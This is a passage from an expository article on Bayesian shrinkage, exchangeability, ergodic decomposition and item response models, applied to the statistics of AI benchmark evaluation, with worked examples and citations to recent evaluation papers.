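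The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the exceptions. He started at 0.400 and hit 0.346 over the rest of the season, so his early average was 0.054 too high, while his shrunken estimate of 0.290 was 0.056 too low.

Albert describes a later analysis in which Morris calculated uncertainty intervals from the same data. The empirical Bayes intervals were much shorter than the conventional ones, yet they contained all 18 later averages, compared with 17 for the conventional intervals.

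Eighteen players in one season are a small test, and their similar abilities favor the method. But Efron and Morris write that they tried only three examples for the paper and reported all of them, and shrinkage at least halved the error in each.

### What exchangeability adds

Shrinkage can reduce total error even if the units have nothing to do with one another. In 1961 James and Stein proved this for the estimator

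$$\hat\mu_i=\left(1-\frac{N-2}{S}\right)z_i,$$

which is the empirical Bayes rule above. If there are at least three units, with independent normal errors of known and equal variance, its expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw scores *whatever the true values are*. The theorem assumes no prior and no exchangeability. A version that shrinks towards the average of the scores needs at least four units.

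Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, discuss an example in which a statistician adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign, the method shrinks the estimate towards the overall average of about 27%. If the statistician counts domestic cars instead, it shrinks 60% towards roughly the same average. The two estimates contradict each other, but either choice lowers the expected total error.

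The theorem doesn't guarantee a large gain. For ten units, the raw scores have an expected total error of 10. Efron and Morris's paper gives an upper bound of $10-64/(8+D)$ for the shrunken estimates, where $D$ is the total squared distance of the true values from the point of shrinkage. If all ten values lie exactly at that point, the error is 2. If each lies ten standard errors away, the bound is 9.94.

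Exchangeability gives an evaluator a reason to shrink the estimates for a particular set of units toward a common value. If the sequence of exchangeable units could continue indefinitely, their latent qualities are draws from one unknown distribution, so each unit's score is evidence about the others. Nobody would judge batting averages and the share of foreign cars exchangeable, so this reason doesn't apply to them. Vassend and colleagues show that a Bayesian who considers two quantities completely unrelated gains nothing by estimating them together, even if the goal is to lower total error.

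James and Stein's theorem concerns the total expected error, so estimates for some units can become less accurate. If the units are exchangeable and the method treats them alike, each has the same expected error before testing, so lowering the total lowers it for every unit. This argument did not apply to Clemente, because Efron and Morris already knew from other seasons that he was exceptional.

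### Partial pooling on AI evaluation data

Many AI evaluators replace the Beta prior on each success rate $p$ with a normal distribution on its *log-odds*, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which can take any value. Luettgau and colleagues use this approach in HiBayES, with up to three levels: models, domains and subdomains.

Pooling changes little when each unit has plenty of data. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science coding problems, HiBayES gave 95% intervals of 0.34 to 0.40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.47 to 0.53 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was also clearly ahead in a conventional test.

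The prior matters much more with small samples. In the comparison of coding and reasoning described earlier, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that put about 95% of its probability on a between-domain spread below 0.2 in log-odds. The two estimated success rates are 1.8 apart on that scale, and it took thousands of results to override the prior. With 20 items per domain and a spread of 0.1, each domain's own score would have had less than 5% of the weight in its estimate. A HiBayES evaluation that small needs a carefully chosen prior, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what the prior implies before fitting the model.

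The common value can differ between groups of units. *OpenGameEval* (2026) covers 13 models on 84 game-programming tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its statistical model groups the models' abilities by provider, because models from the same provider share training data and tools.

Luettgau and colleagues ran four models repeatedly on GAIA's 165 tasks, 11,650 runs in total. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. A *binomial* model, which treats runs as independent given the model, task and reasoning effort, fitted these data poorly. A *beta-binomial* model, which draws a separate success rate from a Beta distribution for each combination, fitted better.

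Statisticians call this extra variation *overdispersion*. If a combination has an average success rate of $p$ and a concentration of $\kappa$, the number of successes in $n$ runs has variance

$$np(1-p)\left[1+\frac{n-1}{\kappa+1}\right].$$

For ten runs with $p=0.5$, the binomial standard deviation is 1.6 successes. With $\kappa=1$, it is 3.7.

In *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), Buran and Čadek measured overdispersion on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. They added one concentration parameter to the *Rasch model*, in which the log-odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty, and this markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks. The ranking of agents hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard approaches substantially understated the uncertainty. An evaluator who used them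 could rank the agents correctly but be too confident that one agent beats another.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in tests of how well AI systems find real software vulnerabilities. The beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 points better than the binomial one on a measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 21.

Overdispersion might arise because agents have particular strengths on particular tasks, or because repeated runs are correlated for some other reason. The counts alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because by de Finetti's theorem, exchangeable runs that are still correlated have the same probabilities as runs that are independent given an extra hidden success rate. In either case, treating the runs as independent gives an agent's own score too much weight. With $\kappa=1$, ten runs on one task provide about as much evidence of the agent's average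 success rate as 1.8 independent results.

Statistical models for small evaluations sometimes leave out the tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses mixtures of Beta distributions for evaluations with few trials. Its model ignores the difficulty that questions share, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Deciding when to stop testing

Evaluators can also use a posterior to decide how much testing they need. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation when the estimate is precise enough. In the tool's main test, the target was a 97% interval less than 0.05 wide. Optstop can also end an evaluation before reaching the target if further runs barely narrow the interval.

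Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, with three types of score and three levels of performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, usually 200 items with ten runs each. Pilditch ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, 81% on average, and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For pass-or-fail scores, it would have saved between 59% and 84% of the trials.

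These are savings in trials, but some settings also skipped items. With continuous scores, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 trials, which would leave at least 58 of the 200 items untested. The accuracy of the final score then depends on how closely the untested items resemble the tested ones. Pilditch therefore assumes that observations within each group are exchangeable and that items come in random order. If a benchmark listed its easy items first, stopping early would make the model look more capable than it is.

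A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In Pilditch's simulations with moderately varied items, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. Rare successes are another concern, because a model that solves one task in 200 may well fail every early trial. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. Users can also centre the prior on an earlier result, which helps only if that result is still relevant.

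### An unsafe variant among safe ones

Shrinkage works worst for a unit whose true value is far from the others. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten units, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one with a true value of 4. Shrinkage reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates for all nine units in the main group, but it nearly doubled the outlier's average squared error, from 1.08 to 2.04.

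In a safety evaluation, the outlier may matter most, and a shared prior can hide it. Suppose an evaluator has tested many safe variants and settled on a Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean of 1%, for the rate at which a variant complies with harmful requests. A new variant then complies with 5 of 20 requests, or 25%. Its pooled estimate is 6/120, or 5%, so it would pass a rule that rejects variants with an estimated rate above 10%. The probability that its true rate exceeds 10% is about 2% under the shared prior, compared with about 99% under a flat prior.

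The evaluator should doubt the prior here, because under it a variant would comply with five or more of 20 requests only about once in 12,000 tests. The new variant probably belongs to a different population, which a single Beta distribution centred on the safe variants can't represent. Testing the new variant further would help only slowly. After 50 harmful responses to 200 requests, the pooled estimate would still be only 17%. Including more safe variants would not help, because the new one would then have even less influence on the estimated spread.

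Some shrinkage may still be appropriate. If an evaluator tests a thousand equally safe variants, the worst score will be mostly due to chance. But a method that minimises total error gives a missed danger no more weight than an equally large error about a harmless variant. Vassend and colleagues argue that whether to aim for accuracy across a group or for each member depends on the investigator's goals. A decision to release one variant depends on the accuracy of that variant's estimate.

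One compromise is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate from the unit's own score. In the baseball data, a limit of one standard error raises Clemente's estimate from 0.294 to 0.334 and loses only about 10% of the overall benefit. For the variant that complied with 5 of 20 requests, the same limit would keep the estimate at or above 15%, so the variant would fail the 10% rule. Another option is a prior that allows for outliers, which would shrink such a variant's estimate much less. If the evaluator already knows that the variant is different, for example because its developer removed its safety training, the evaluator has no reason to judge it exchangeable with the others and can leave it out of the pool instead.

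## What does the ergodic decomposition add?

Evaluators often can't justify assuming full exchangeability. Items may be interchangeable only within a topic, and a run may depend on the runs just before it. The ergodic decomposition extends de Finetti's theorem to weaker symmetries that fit such cases. It also shows a limit on pooling that no amount of data from a single source can remove.

### The theorem

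A distribution is *invariant* under a family of transformations, such as all reorderings of the items, if no transformation in the family changes it. According to the ergodic decomposition theorem, every invariant distribution is a mixture of *ergodic* ones, which are invariant distributions that are not themselves mixtures of different invariant distributions.

With three items and all six reorderings, there are four ergodic distributions, one for each possible number of solved items. Each makes all patterns with that number of solved items equally likely, as in the earlier example of a model known to have solved exactly two. Every exchangeable distribution for three items is a mixture of these four. The weak-or-strong variant mixes them with weights 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.26 for zero, one, two and three solved items.

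In general, an invariant distribution is ergodic if it gives every invariant event a probability of 0 or 1. An event is *invariant* if the transformations never change whether it happens. For example, "the model solved exactly two items" is invariant under reordering, but "the model solved item 1" is not.

Ergodic distributions are also the *extreme points* of the set of invariant distributions, meaning those that are not a weighted average of two different invariant distributions. Suppose an invariant event has probability 0.3 under some invariant distribution. Conditioning on whether the event happens gives two different invariant distributions, and averaging them with weights 0.3 and 0.7 gives back the original. An invariant distribution that is not ergodic is therefore never an extreme point, and the converse also holds.

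In symbols, let $\mathcal T$ be the family of transformations and $\mathrm{Erg}(\mathcal T)$ the set of its ergodic distributions. A distribution $P$ is invariant if and only if there is a probability distribution $\mu$ on $\mathrm{Erg}(\mathcal T)$ such that, for every event $A$,

$$P(A)=\int_{\mathrm{Erg}(\mathcal T)}\nu(A)\,\mu(d\nu).$$

This is de Finetti's formula with ergodic distributions $\nu$ in place of success rates. These distributions are the *ergodic components* of $P$, and $\mu$ is again the mixing distribution.

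Only one $\mu$ fits a given $P$. Lauritzen (1984), in *Extreme Point Models in Statistics*, expresses this by calling the set of invariant distributions a simplex, the general version of a triangle. Each point of a triangle is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way, whereas the centre of a square is the average of either pair of opposite corners.

*Subsampling large graphs and invariance in networks* (Orbanz, 2017) states the theorem under two technical conditions. The possible data must form a *standard Borel space*, which covers sequences and tables of numbers, grades or texts. The family of transformations must be *separable*, meaning some countable subset of it has the same invariant distributions as the whole family. Ordinary evaluation data and the symmetries below meet both conditions, so in practice the doubtful assumption is the symmetry itself.

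John von Neumann proved the original ergodic decomposition theorem in 1932, for processes whose distribution stays the same over time. V. S. Varadarajan extended it to a wide class of transformation groups in 1963. In 1978, Eugene Dynkin derived many such decompositions, including de Finetti's, from one argument about sufficient statistics. Orbanz, who combines several published versions, calls the result "folklore".

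The choice of symmetry determines the components:

| Changes that make no difference | Ergodic components |
|---|---|
| Any reordering | Iid sequences |
| Reordering within known groups | Independent results, with one distribution per group |
| Rearrangements that keep the start and the transition counts | Markov chains, if the process keeps returning to its start |
| Dropping the first result | Stationary ergodic processes |
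| Any rotation | Iid normal sequences with mean zero |

Reordering the rows and columns of a table separately has components of its own, which suit tables of models and items.

### Permutations

For infinite sequences and all finite reorderings, the ergodic decomposition theorem becomes de Finetti's theorem. An extreme point must then be iid, by the following argument. Let $P$ be an exchangeable distribution for passes and failures that is an extreme point, and suppose that both results are possible. Given either first result, the remaining results are still exchangeable. Mixing the two conditional distributions gives the distribution of the results from the second onwards, which is $P$ again because the sequence is infinite and exchangeable. Since $P$ is an extreme point, it is not a mixture of two different exchangeable distributions. Both conditional distributions must therefore equal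 $P$, so the first result is independent of the others. Repeating the argument from the second result onwards shows that all the results are independent.

The argument fails for three items, because dropping one leaves only two. This is why ergodic distributions for three items can have dependent results.

Hewitt and Savage proved the converse, that every iid sequence is an extreme point. According to *Full classification of de Finetti type theorems for \*-random variables* (2025), Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved that infinite *spreadable* sequences are also mixtures of iid ones. A sequence is spreadable if each of its infinite subsequences has the same distribution as the whole, a condition that looks weaker than exchangeability. An evaluator with an endless supply of items therefore needs to judge only that skipping some of them doesn't change the distribution of the results.

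### Time shifts

A sequence is *stationary* if dropping the first result and renumbering the rest leaves its distribution unchanged. Every infinite exchangeable sequence is stationary, but in a stationary sequence the probability of the next result can depend on the order of the earlier ones.

Suppose the first run is equally likely to pass or fail, and each later run repeats the previous result with probability 0.9. This process is stationary and ergodic, and its share of passes always tends to 0.5. Consecutive runs have a correlation of 0.8, so 900 runs estimate the long-run rate only about as precisely as 100 independent runs would. Twelve failures followed by twelve passes have a probability of about 0.005, compared with 0.00000006 for a fair coin. A long streak of passes can therefore look like a change in the model even when the process has not changed.

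Stationarity also allows an evaluator to learn from the order of results. Schwarz objected that exchangeability gives no special significance to sixteen strictly alternating tosses. A process that starts with a random result and then alternates forever is an ergodic component for time shifts. An evaluator who assumes only stationarity can give this process some prior weight and, after sixteen alternating results, predict that the alternation will continue.

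The disadvantage is that the unknown quantity is now an entire process, in which each result may depend on results arbitrarily far back. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, note that ergodic processes can converge arbitrarily slowly. No fixed number of runs is enough for all of them, so an evaluator who wants an error bar must also assume something about how quickly the dependence on earlier results weakens.

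### Rotations

A larger family of transformations leaves fewer invariant distributions and simpler components. An infinite sequence of numbers is *rotatable* if, for every $n$, rotating its first $n$ values as a point in $n$-dimensional space leaves their distribution unchanged. David Freedman proved in 1962 that every such sequence has the form

$$X_j=\tau\,\eta_j,$$

where the $\eta_j$ are independent standard normal variables and $\tau\ge 0$ is a random scale, independent of them. Given $\tau$, the results are iid normal with mean zero, so the only latent quantity is the scale.

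Evans and Raban (2019), in *Rotatable random sequences in local fields*, explain why this is plausible. They count every orthogonal, or distance-preserving, linear transformation as a rotation, including reordering the coordinates. Rotatable sequences are therefore exchangeable, so by de Finetti's theorem they are mixtures of iid sequences. A result of James Clerk Maxwell then identifies the components. If two independent errors $x$ and $y$ have a rotation-symmetric joint density, the logarithm of that density is a sum of one term for $x$ and one for $y$ because the errors are independent, and it depends only on $x^2+y^2$ because of the symmetry. Each term must then be a constant plus a multiple of the squared error, which gives the normal curve.

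Rotational symmetry is a strong assumption, however. Suppose an evaluator compares an automated grader's marks with the correct marks. Under rotational symmetry, errors of 5, 0, 0 and 0 on four answers have the same probability density as four errors of 2.5, because the squares add up to 25 in both cases. Anyone who expects the grader to be accurate on most answers and occasionally far off should reject that symmetry. A weaker symmetry, under rotations that leave the average unchanged, gives iid normal sequences whose mean is unknown as well as their scale. Hierarchical models that assume normally distributed log-odds across AI systems need an assumption like this weaker symmetry in addition to exchangeability.

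### Partial exchangeability

Data are *partially exchangeable* if their distribution is invariant only under a restricted set of rearrangements. De Finetti's own version allows reordering within known groups. Suppose a benchmark has arithmetic items and tax items, and the evaluator could imagine an endless supply of both. If reordering within each kind makes no difference, a pattern with $s_1$ successes on $n_1$ arithmetic items and $s_2$ on $n_2$ tax items has probability

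$$\int \theta_1^{s_1}(1-\theta_1)^{n_1-s_1}\,\theta_2^{s_2}(1-\theta_2)^{n_2-s_2}\,\mu(d\theta_1,d\theta_2).$$

Each ergodic component is a pair of success rates, and their joint distribution $\mu$ determines how much the evaluator can learn about one group from the other. Suppose each rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the two rates are equal. If results on many arithmetic items show that $\theta_1=0.8$, the probability of success on a tax item rises from 0.5 to 0.68. It would have stayed at 0.5 if the evaluator had judged the two rates independent. Partial exchangeability permits both judgements and many others, so it does not by itself justify pooling across groups.

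Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, study a kind of partial exchangeability that allows a result to depend on earlier ones. Two sequences must have the same probability if they start in the same state and have the same number of transitions of each kind, such as a failure followed by a pass. If 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure, 00110 and 01100 must be equally probable, because both start with a failure and contain one transition of each of the four kinds. The sequence 00011 also has two passes, but its transitions are different, so it may have a different probability.

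Diaconis and Freedman proved that a *recurrent* process, one that keeps returning to its starting state, has this symmetry if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. In a *Markov chain*, the probabilities for the next result depend only on the current one. For an agent that works through tasks in one long session, the single success rate gives way to two latent qualities, the chance $a$ of passing after a failure and the chance $b$ of passing after a pass. If $n_{01}$ counts the transitions from failure to pass, and so on, a pattern has probability

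$$\int a^{n_{01}}(1-a)^{n_{00}}\,b^{n_{11}}(1-b)^{n_{10}}\,\mu(da,db),$$

given its first result.

The proof relies largely on de Finetti's original theorem, as *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014) outlines. It cuts the sequence into blocks, starting a new one each time the sequence returns to its starting state. Swapping two blocks changes neither the start nor the transition counts, so the blocks are exchangeable and, by de Finetti's theorem, iid given some latent distribution. A process with this symmetry and iid blocks is a Markov chain. Fortini and Petrone also describe a link with de Finetti's version for known groups. For pass-or-fail runs, the groups are the results that follow a failure and the results that follow a pass.

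Recurrence is necessary because the argument needs infinitely many blocks. For example, a tool that always fails three times and then passes forever gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. No other sequence has the same start and transition counts, so the process is partially exchangeable. But it is not a mixture of Markov chains, because the next state in a chain depends only on the current state, not on the number of earlier failures. Halberstam and Hutchcroft (2024) note in *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* that de Finetti had suggested an incorrect version of the theorem without recurrence. They proved a conjecture from 1980 about processes that visit each state only finitely often. In each ergodic component of such a process, the starting state and the number of transitions of each kind are fixed.

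### One realisation shows one component

For any two distinct ergodic components, some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. If the components are iid sequences with pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8, one such event is that the long-run share of passes equals 0.8. An infinite sequence of results therefore identifies the component that produced it, and a long finite sequence usually comes close to identifying it.

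The same sequence contains little information about the mixing distribution. Shalizi and Kontorovich stress that each realisation is informative about only one component, because the component never changes. Their example is a process that is equally likely to produce all zeros or all ones. The first result identifies the component, and no later result can show how likely the other one was. Lauritzen makes the same point about coin tosses, where one infinite sequence yields one limiting share of heads. That share identifies the mixing distribution only if the distribution puts all its weight on a single value.

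Suppose an evaluator studies model families from different developers. Each family has a success rate of either 0.2 or 0.8, and the evaluator considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under "alike", all families share one rate, which is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Under "varied", each family has its own rate, drawn independently with the same probabilities. The evaluator then tests family A without limit and finds that its rate is 0.8.

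That finding had probability 1/2 under both hypotheses, so they are still equally likely. The evaluator knows family A's rate exactly but has learned nothing about the spread among families. For family B, the chance of success on a new item is 0.8 if the families are alike and 0.5 if they are varied, which averages to 0.65. The evaluator's prior entirely determines how much A's results affect the estimate for B.

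Ten items from family B would be more useful than another million from family A. If two of the ten are solved, the odds in favour of "varied" become about 2,000 to 1. If eight are solved, the odds in favour of "alike" become 2 to 1.

An evaluator who already knows the centre can learn a little about the spread from family A's result. For example, if families centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of either 0.02 or 0.2, a rate of 0.8 almost rules out the smaller value. Without knowing the centre, the evaluator cannot estimate the spread from a single family, however many runs it has had.

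The same limit applies to groups of items. Testing one model on endless arithmetic and tax items would reveal its success rate on each group, but not how often the two rates match across models. Only results from other models can provide evidence about that.

Shalizi and Kontorovich conclude that a learner should aim for long-run performance within the component that produced the data. A sample size that is enough for every component is also enough for any mixture of them. An evaluator who wants to know only the long-run success rate of one deployed model can therefore ignore how other models might have performed. Shalizi and Kontorovich call the other components "inaccessible", but an evaluator can often test other models, and needs to do so to pool results across them.

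### Averages over time and over systems

A *time average* is the average over many runs of one system. By the ergodic theorem, it tends to the mean of that system's component. An average over systems may use only a single run from each of many systems. The two agree in the long run if there is only one component, but may differ in a mixture. In the example above, family A's time average is 0.8, while under "varied" the average over families is 0.5.

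Averaging over many families doesn't reveal how much their pass rates vary if each family has only one pass-or-fail run. An overall pass rate of 0.5 would fit a population in which every family has a rate of 0.5, or one in which half have 0.2 and half have 0.8. A second run on each family separates these cases, because the two runs agree 50% of the time when all the rates are equal and 68% of the time when they are split. With unlimited families, two runs on each determine the mean and variance of the pass rates, and each additional run per family determines one further moment of their distribution.

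Time averages are also easy to misread when a system is changing. Suppose a provider improves a model so that its chance of passing rises steadily from 0.5 on run 1 to 0.7 on run 100. Dropping the first 99 runs changes the distribution, so the sequence is not stationary and the theorem for time shifts does not apply. The average over the 100 runs will be about 0.6, which is lower than the current model's 0.7 chance of passing.

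A related theorem covers *asymptotically mean stationary* sequences, which need not be stationary but whose long-run averages converge. If the model's success rate rises and then levels off at 0.9, the ergodic component describes only its behaviour after levelling off. To use earlier results, an evaluator needs a further assumption about how the model changes.

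## Which symmetry suits a table of models and items?

Cells in the same column of a response table share an item's difficulty, and cells in the same row share a model's ability. Treating all the cells as one exchangeable sequence would ignore both.

In the invented table of three variants and four items, three of the twelve cells are 0/5, all in the column for item 4. If the cells were exchangeable, the three zeros would be equally likely to occupy any of the 220 possible sets of three cells. Only four of those sets fill a column, so the zeros would fill a column in about one of every 55 such tables. This pattern is much less surprising to an evaluator who expects some items to be hard for every model.

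A table is *separately exchangeable* if its distribution stays the same when its rows and its columns are permuted independently. Each column moves as a whole, so it still holds every model's results on one item. Row exchangeability would not ensure this. Orbanz and Roy's example is a table of film ratings, with users as rows and films as columns.

In some tables, the rows and columns represent the same things, as when models grade each other's answers. An evaluator must then apply the same permutation to the rows and columns, a weaker symmetry that Orbanz and Roy call *joint exchangeability*.

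### The Aldous-Hoover theorem

Around 1980, David Aldous and Douglas Hoover found the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for tables. An infinite table is separately exchangeable if and only if it has the same distribution as a table of the form

$$X_{ij}=f(U,\;R_i,\;C_j,\;W_{ij}),$$

where $f$ is a fixed function and all the other letters on the right are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. Orbanz and Roy leave out $U$ and make the function itself random, while Austin (2013), in *Exchangeable random measures*, writes the global number explicitly for jointly exchangeable arrays. The two forms are equivalent, because $U$ can select the function.

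| Source of variation | Shared by | Example in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Global, $U$ | Every cell | One automated grader, which may be strict or lenient, marks all the answers |
| Row, $R_i$ | One model's results | The model is generally good at reasoning |
| Column, $C_j$ | One item's results | The question is hard, or its answer key is wrong |
| Cell, $W_{ij}$ | Nothing else | The model memorised this one question, or was lucky on this run |

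For passes and failures, once $U$ is fixed, a function $\varphi(R_i,C_j)$ gives the chance of a pass, and $W_{ij}$ supplies the remaining randomness. Suppose that strong models pass easy items with probability 0.9 and hard items with probability 0.5, while weak models pass easy items with probability 0.5 and hard items with probability 0.1. If both kinds of model and both kinds of item are equally common, two cells in the same row or the same column have a correlation of 0.16, and cells that share neither have a correlation of 0. In a single exchangeable sequence, every pair would have the same correlation.

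Comparisons between models are more precise when the models share items, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels. If an evaluator tests two strong models on the same 100 random items, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. With a separate set of 100 random items for each model, it would be 6.5 points. An analysis that ignores the item columns does not account for this reduction.

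The theorem is also an ergodic decomposition. *Rasch Models with Exchangeable Rows and Columns* (Lauritzen, 2003) cites a result from Aldous that the components are the tables in which blocks with no row or column in common are independent. Fixing the global term $U$ produces such a table. One table therefore comes from one component, so adding rows and columns can't show how much $U$ varies. If one grader marked every answer, the evaluator would have to have other graders re-mark answers to find out how much the choice of grader matters.

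The cell term has a similar limit. With one run per cell, an evaluator can't distinguish a lucky run from a lasting match between one model and one item, but repeated runs can separate the two.

The theorem does little to narrow the choice of statistical model, because $\varphi$ can be almost any function and many different functions give the same distribution of tables. Lauritzen calls this description of the components "too implicit to be useful for statistical purposes". Evaluators need a specific form for $\varphi$, and many take one from educational testing.

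### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that estimate a test-taker's ability and the properties of the test items from the same table of answers. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed the simplest one for psychological tests. If $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$ and $b_j$ the difficulty of item $j$, then

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

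Rasch treated all the answers as independent given the abilities and difficulties. A model with ability 1.2 that attempts an item of difficulty 0.4 has log-odds of passing of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The odds are $e^{0.8}=2.23$, so the chance of a pass is 2.23/3.23, or 0.69.

An item response model has the Aldous-Hoover form if $R_i$ determines AI model $i$'s ability, $C_j$ determines item $j$'s difficulty, and the AI model passes the item when $W_{ij}$ is below the probability calculated from that ability and difficulty. The global term determines the distributions of abilities and difficulties.

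The Rasch model adds a strong assumption to the symmetry. The gap in log-odds between two models must be the same on every item, so the better model is more likely to succeed on each item. In the invented table, the base release did better than the fine-tune on item 2 (5/5 against 4/5) but worse on item 3 (2/5 against 4/5). Under the Rasch model, at least one of these differences must be due to chance, which is quite possible with only five runs per cell.

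The *two-parameter model* adds a *discrimination* $a_j$ for each item:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big).$$

Discrimination measures how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones. The following table compares two models on three items that all have difficulty 0.4.

| Discrimination | Chance for ability 0 | Chance for ability 1.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
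| 1 (Rasch) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The stronger model is still ahead on every item, but the items' order of difficulty now depends on the model. The item with discrimination 2 is the hardest of the three for the weaker model and the easiest for the stronger one. In the Rasch model, the number of items solved contains all the information about a model's ability, whereas in the two-parameter model each solved item counts towards the ability estimate in proportion to its discrimination.

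Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, write the log-odds as $a_j\theta_i+d_j$, where $d_j$ is the item's *easiness*. They fitted this to 2,211 models on six benchmarks, the largest with 12,032 items. A standard package for item response models failed to converge on four of the six, so they developed a faster method. They also require $a_j$ to be zero or more, which rules out items on which better models do worse. Symmetry alone allows such items, and a wrong answer key could easily produce one.

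### When do totals justify the Rasch model?

Rasch noticed that his model gives the same probability to all tables with the same row and column totals. In it, the odds that AI model $i$ solves item $j$ are $\alpha_i\beta_j$, where $\alpha_i=e^{\theta_i}$ and $\beta_j=e^{-b_j}$. Suppose model 1 solves only item 1 and model 2 solves only item 2. The probability of this table is $\alpha_1\beta_1\alpha_2\beta_2$, divided by a denominator that is the same for every table. If model 1 solves only item 2 and model 2 solves only item 1, the numerator is $\alpha_1\beta_2\alpha_2\beta_1$, which is the same number.

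Lauritzen proved a converse for infinite pass-or-fail tables. Suppose a table is separately exchangeable, and the probability of any finite block depends only on the block's row and column totals. Then the table's distribution is a unique mixture of what Lauritzen calls random Rasch distributions. If no cell is certain in advance to be a pass or a failure, each component is an ordinary Rasch model with abilities drawn independently from one distribution and difficulties drawn independently from another.

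The main step uses the exchange of successes in the two-by-two example. Any table can be turned into any other with the same totals by a series of such exchanges, so each exchange must leave the probability unchanged. If $r(u,v)$ is the odds of a pass for a model of type $u$ on an item of type $v$, this requires

$$r(u,v)\,r(u^*,v^*)=r(u,v^*)\,r(u^*,v)$$

for any two types of model and any two types of item. Holding $u^*$ and $v^*$ fixed shows that $r(u,v)$ is a function of $u$ times a function of $v$. The logarithm of that product is an ability minus a difficulty.

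Symmetry alone is not enough for this result. Lauritzen compares two tables:

$$x=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both tables have row totals of 1, 1, 2 and column totals of 1, 1, 2, but the first has determinant 1 and the second has determinant 0. Permuting rows or columns can change only the sign of a determinant, so no such permutation turns one table into the other. Separate exchangeability therefore allows them to have different probabilities.

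They do have different probabilities if a pass has probability $uv$, with $u$ and $v$ uniform between 0 and 1. Results might follow this rule if an item's software environment works with probability $v$ and the agent then completes the task with probability $u$. An evaluator who expects failures of this kind has reason to doubt the Rasch model even if the agents and the items are exchangeable.

Lauritzen's theorem also allows components in which some results are certain. In the simplest, a model passes every item up to its ability and fails every harder one. In another, models of medium ability follow a Rasch model on items of medium difficulty, and every other result is certain. Mixtures of such components may suit data like those of Zhou and colleagues, where on most problems a model either always succeeded or always failed.

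Lauritzen (2008), in *Exchangeable Rasch matrices*, extends the analysis to tables with a weaker form of exchangeability, with social networks as the intended application.

### Two judgements of exchangeability

An analyst who treats both model abilities and item difficulties as random draws from unknown distributions assumes that the models are exchangeable with one another and that the items are too. An evaluator who drew the items at random from a question bank may accept the assumption for the items but reject it for the models.

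We can keep the symmetry for items and drop it for models. Each column then becomes a single outcome, and de Finetti's theorem applies to the sequence of columns. With three variants, an item can produce eight patterns of passes and failures, and the items are independent draws from an unknown distribution over those eight patterns. This assumes nothing about how the variants resemble each other. But the number of patterns doubles with each additional model, so 192 models have about $6\times10^{57}$ patterns, too many to estimate a distribution over without further structure.

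Analysts usually supply the structure by keeping an item response model and treating each ability as a fixed unknown number. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 4,272 models, because the abilities of language models may be skewed or clustered in ways a normal distribution can't represent. There is some reason to expect clusters in this dataset, since about 98% of the models were community-made variants, mostly of a small set of related base models.

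Treating each model's ability as a fixed unknown gives no basis for predicting a new model's ability, and it can also distort the estimated difficulties. If the number of items stays small, testing more models doesn't remove this error, because each new model adds another ability to estimate. In a Rasch model with only two items, if all the abilities and difficulties are estimated together by maximum likelihood, the estimated gap between the two difficulties approaches twice the true gap as the number of models grows. Xie and colleagues therefore guarantee accuracy only when there are many models and many items.

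### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, one tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, and another tests whether it gives truthful answers. Rivera and colleagues ran each available pair of model and item once, with the sampling temperature set to zero to reduce randomness, and fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark.

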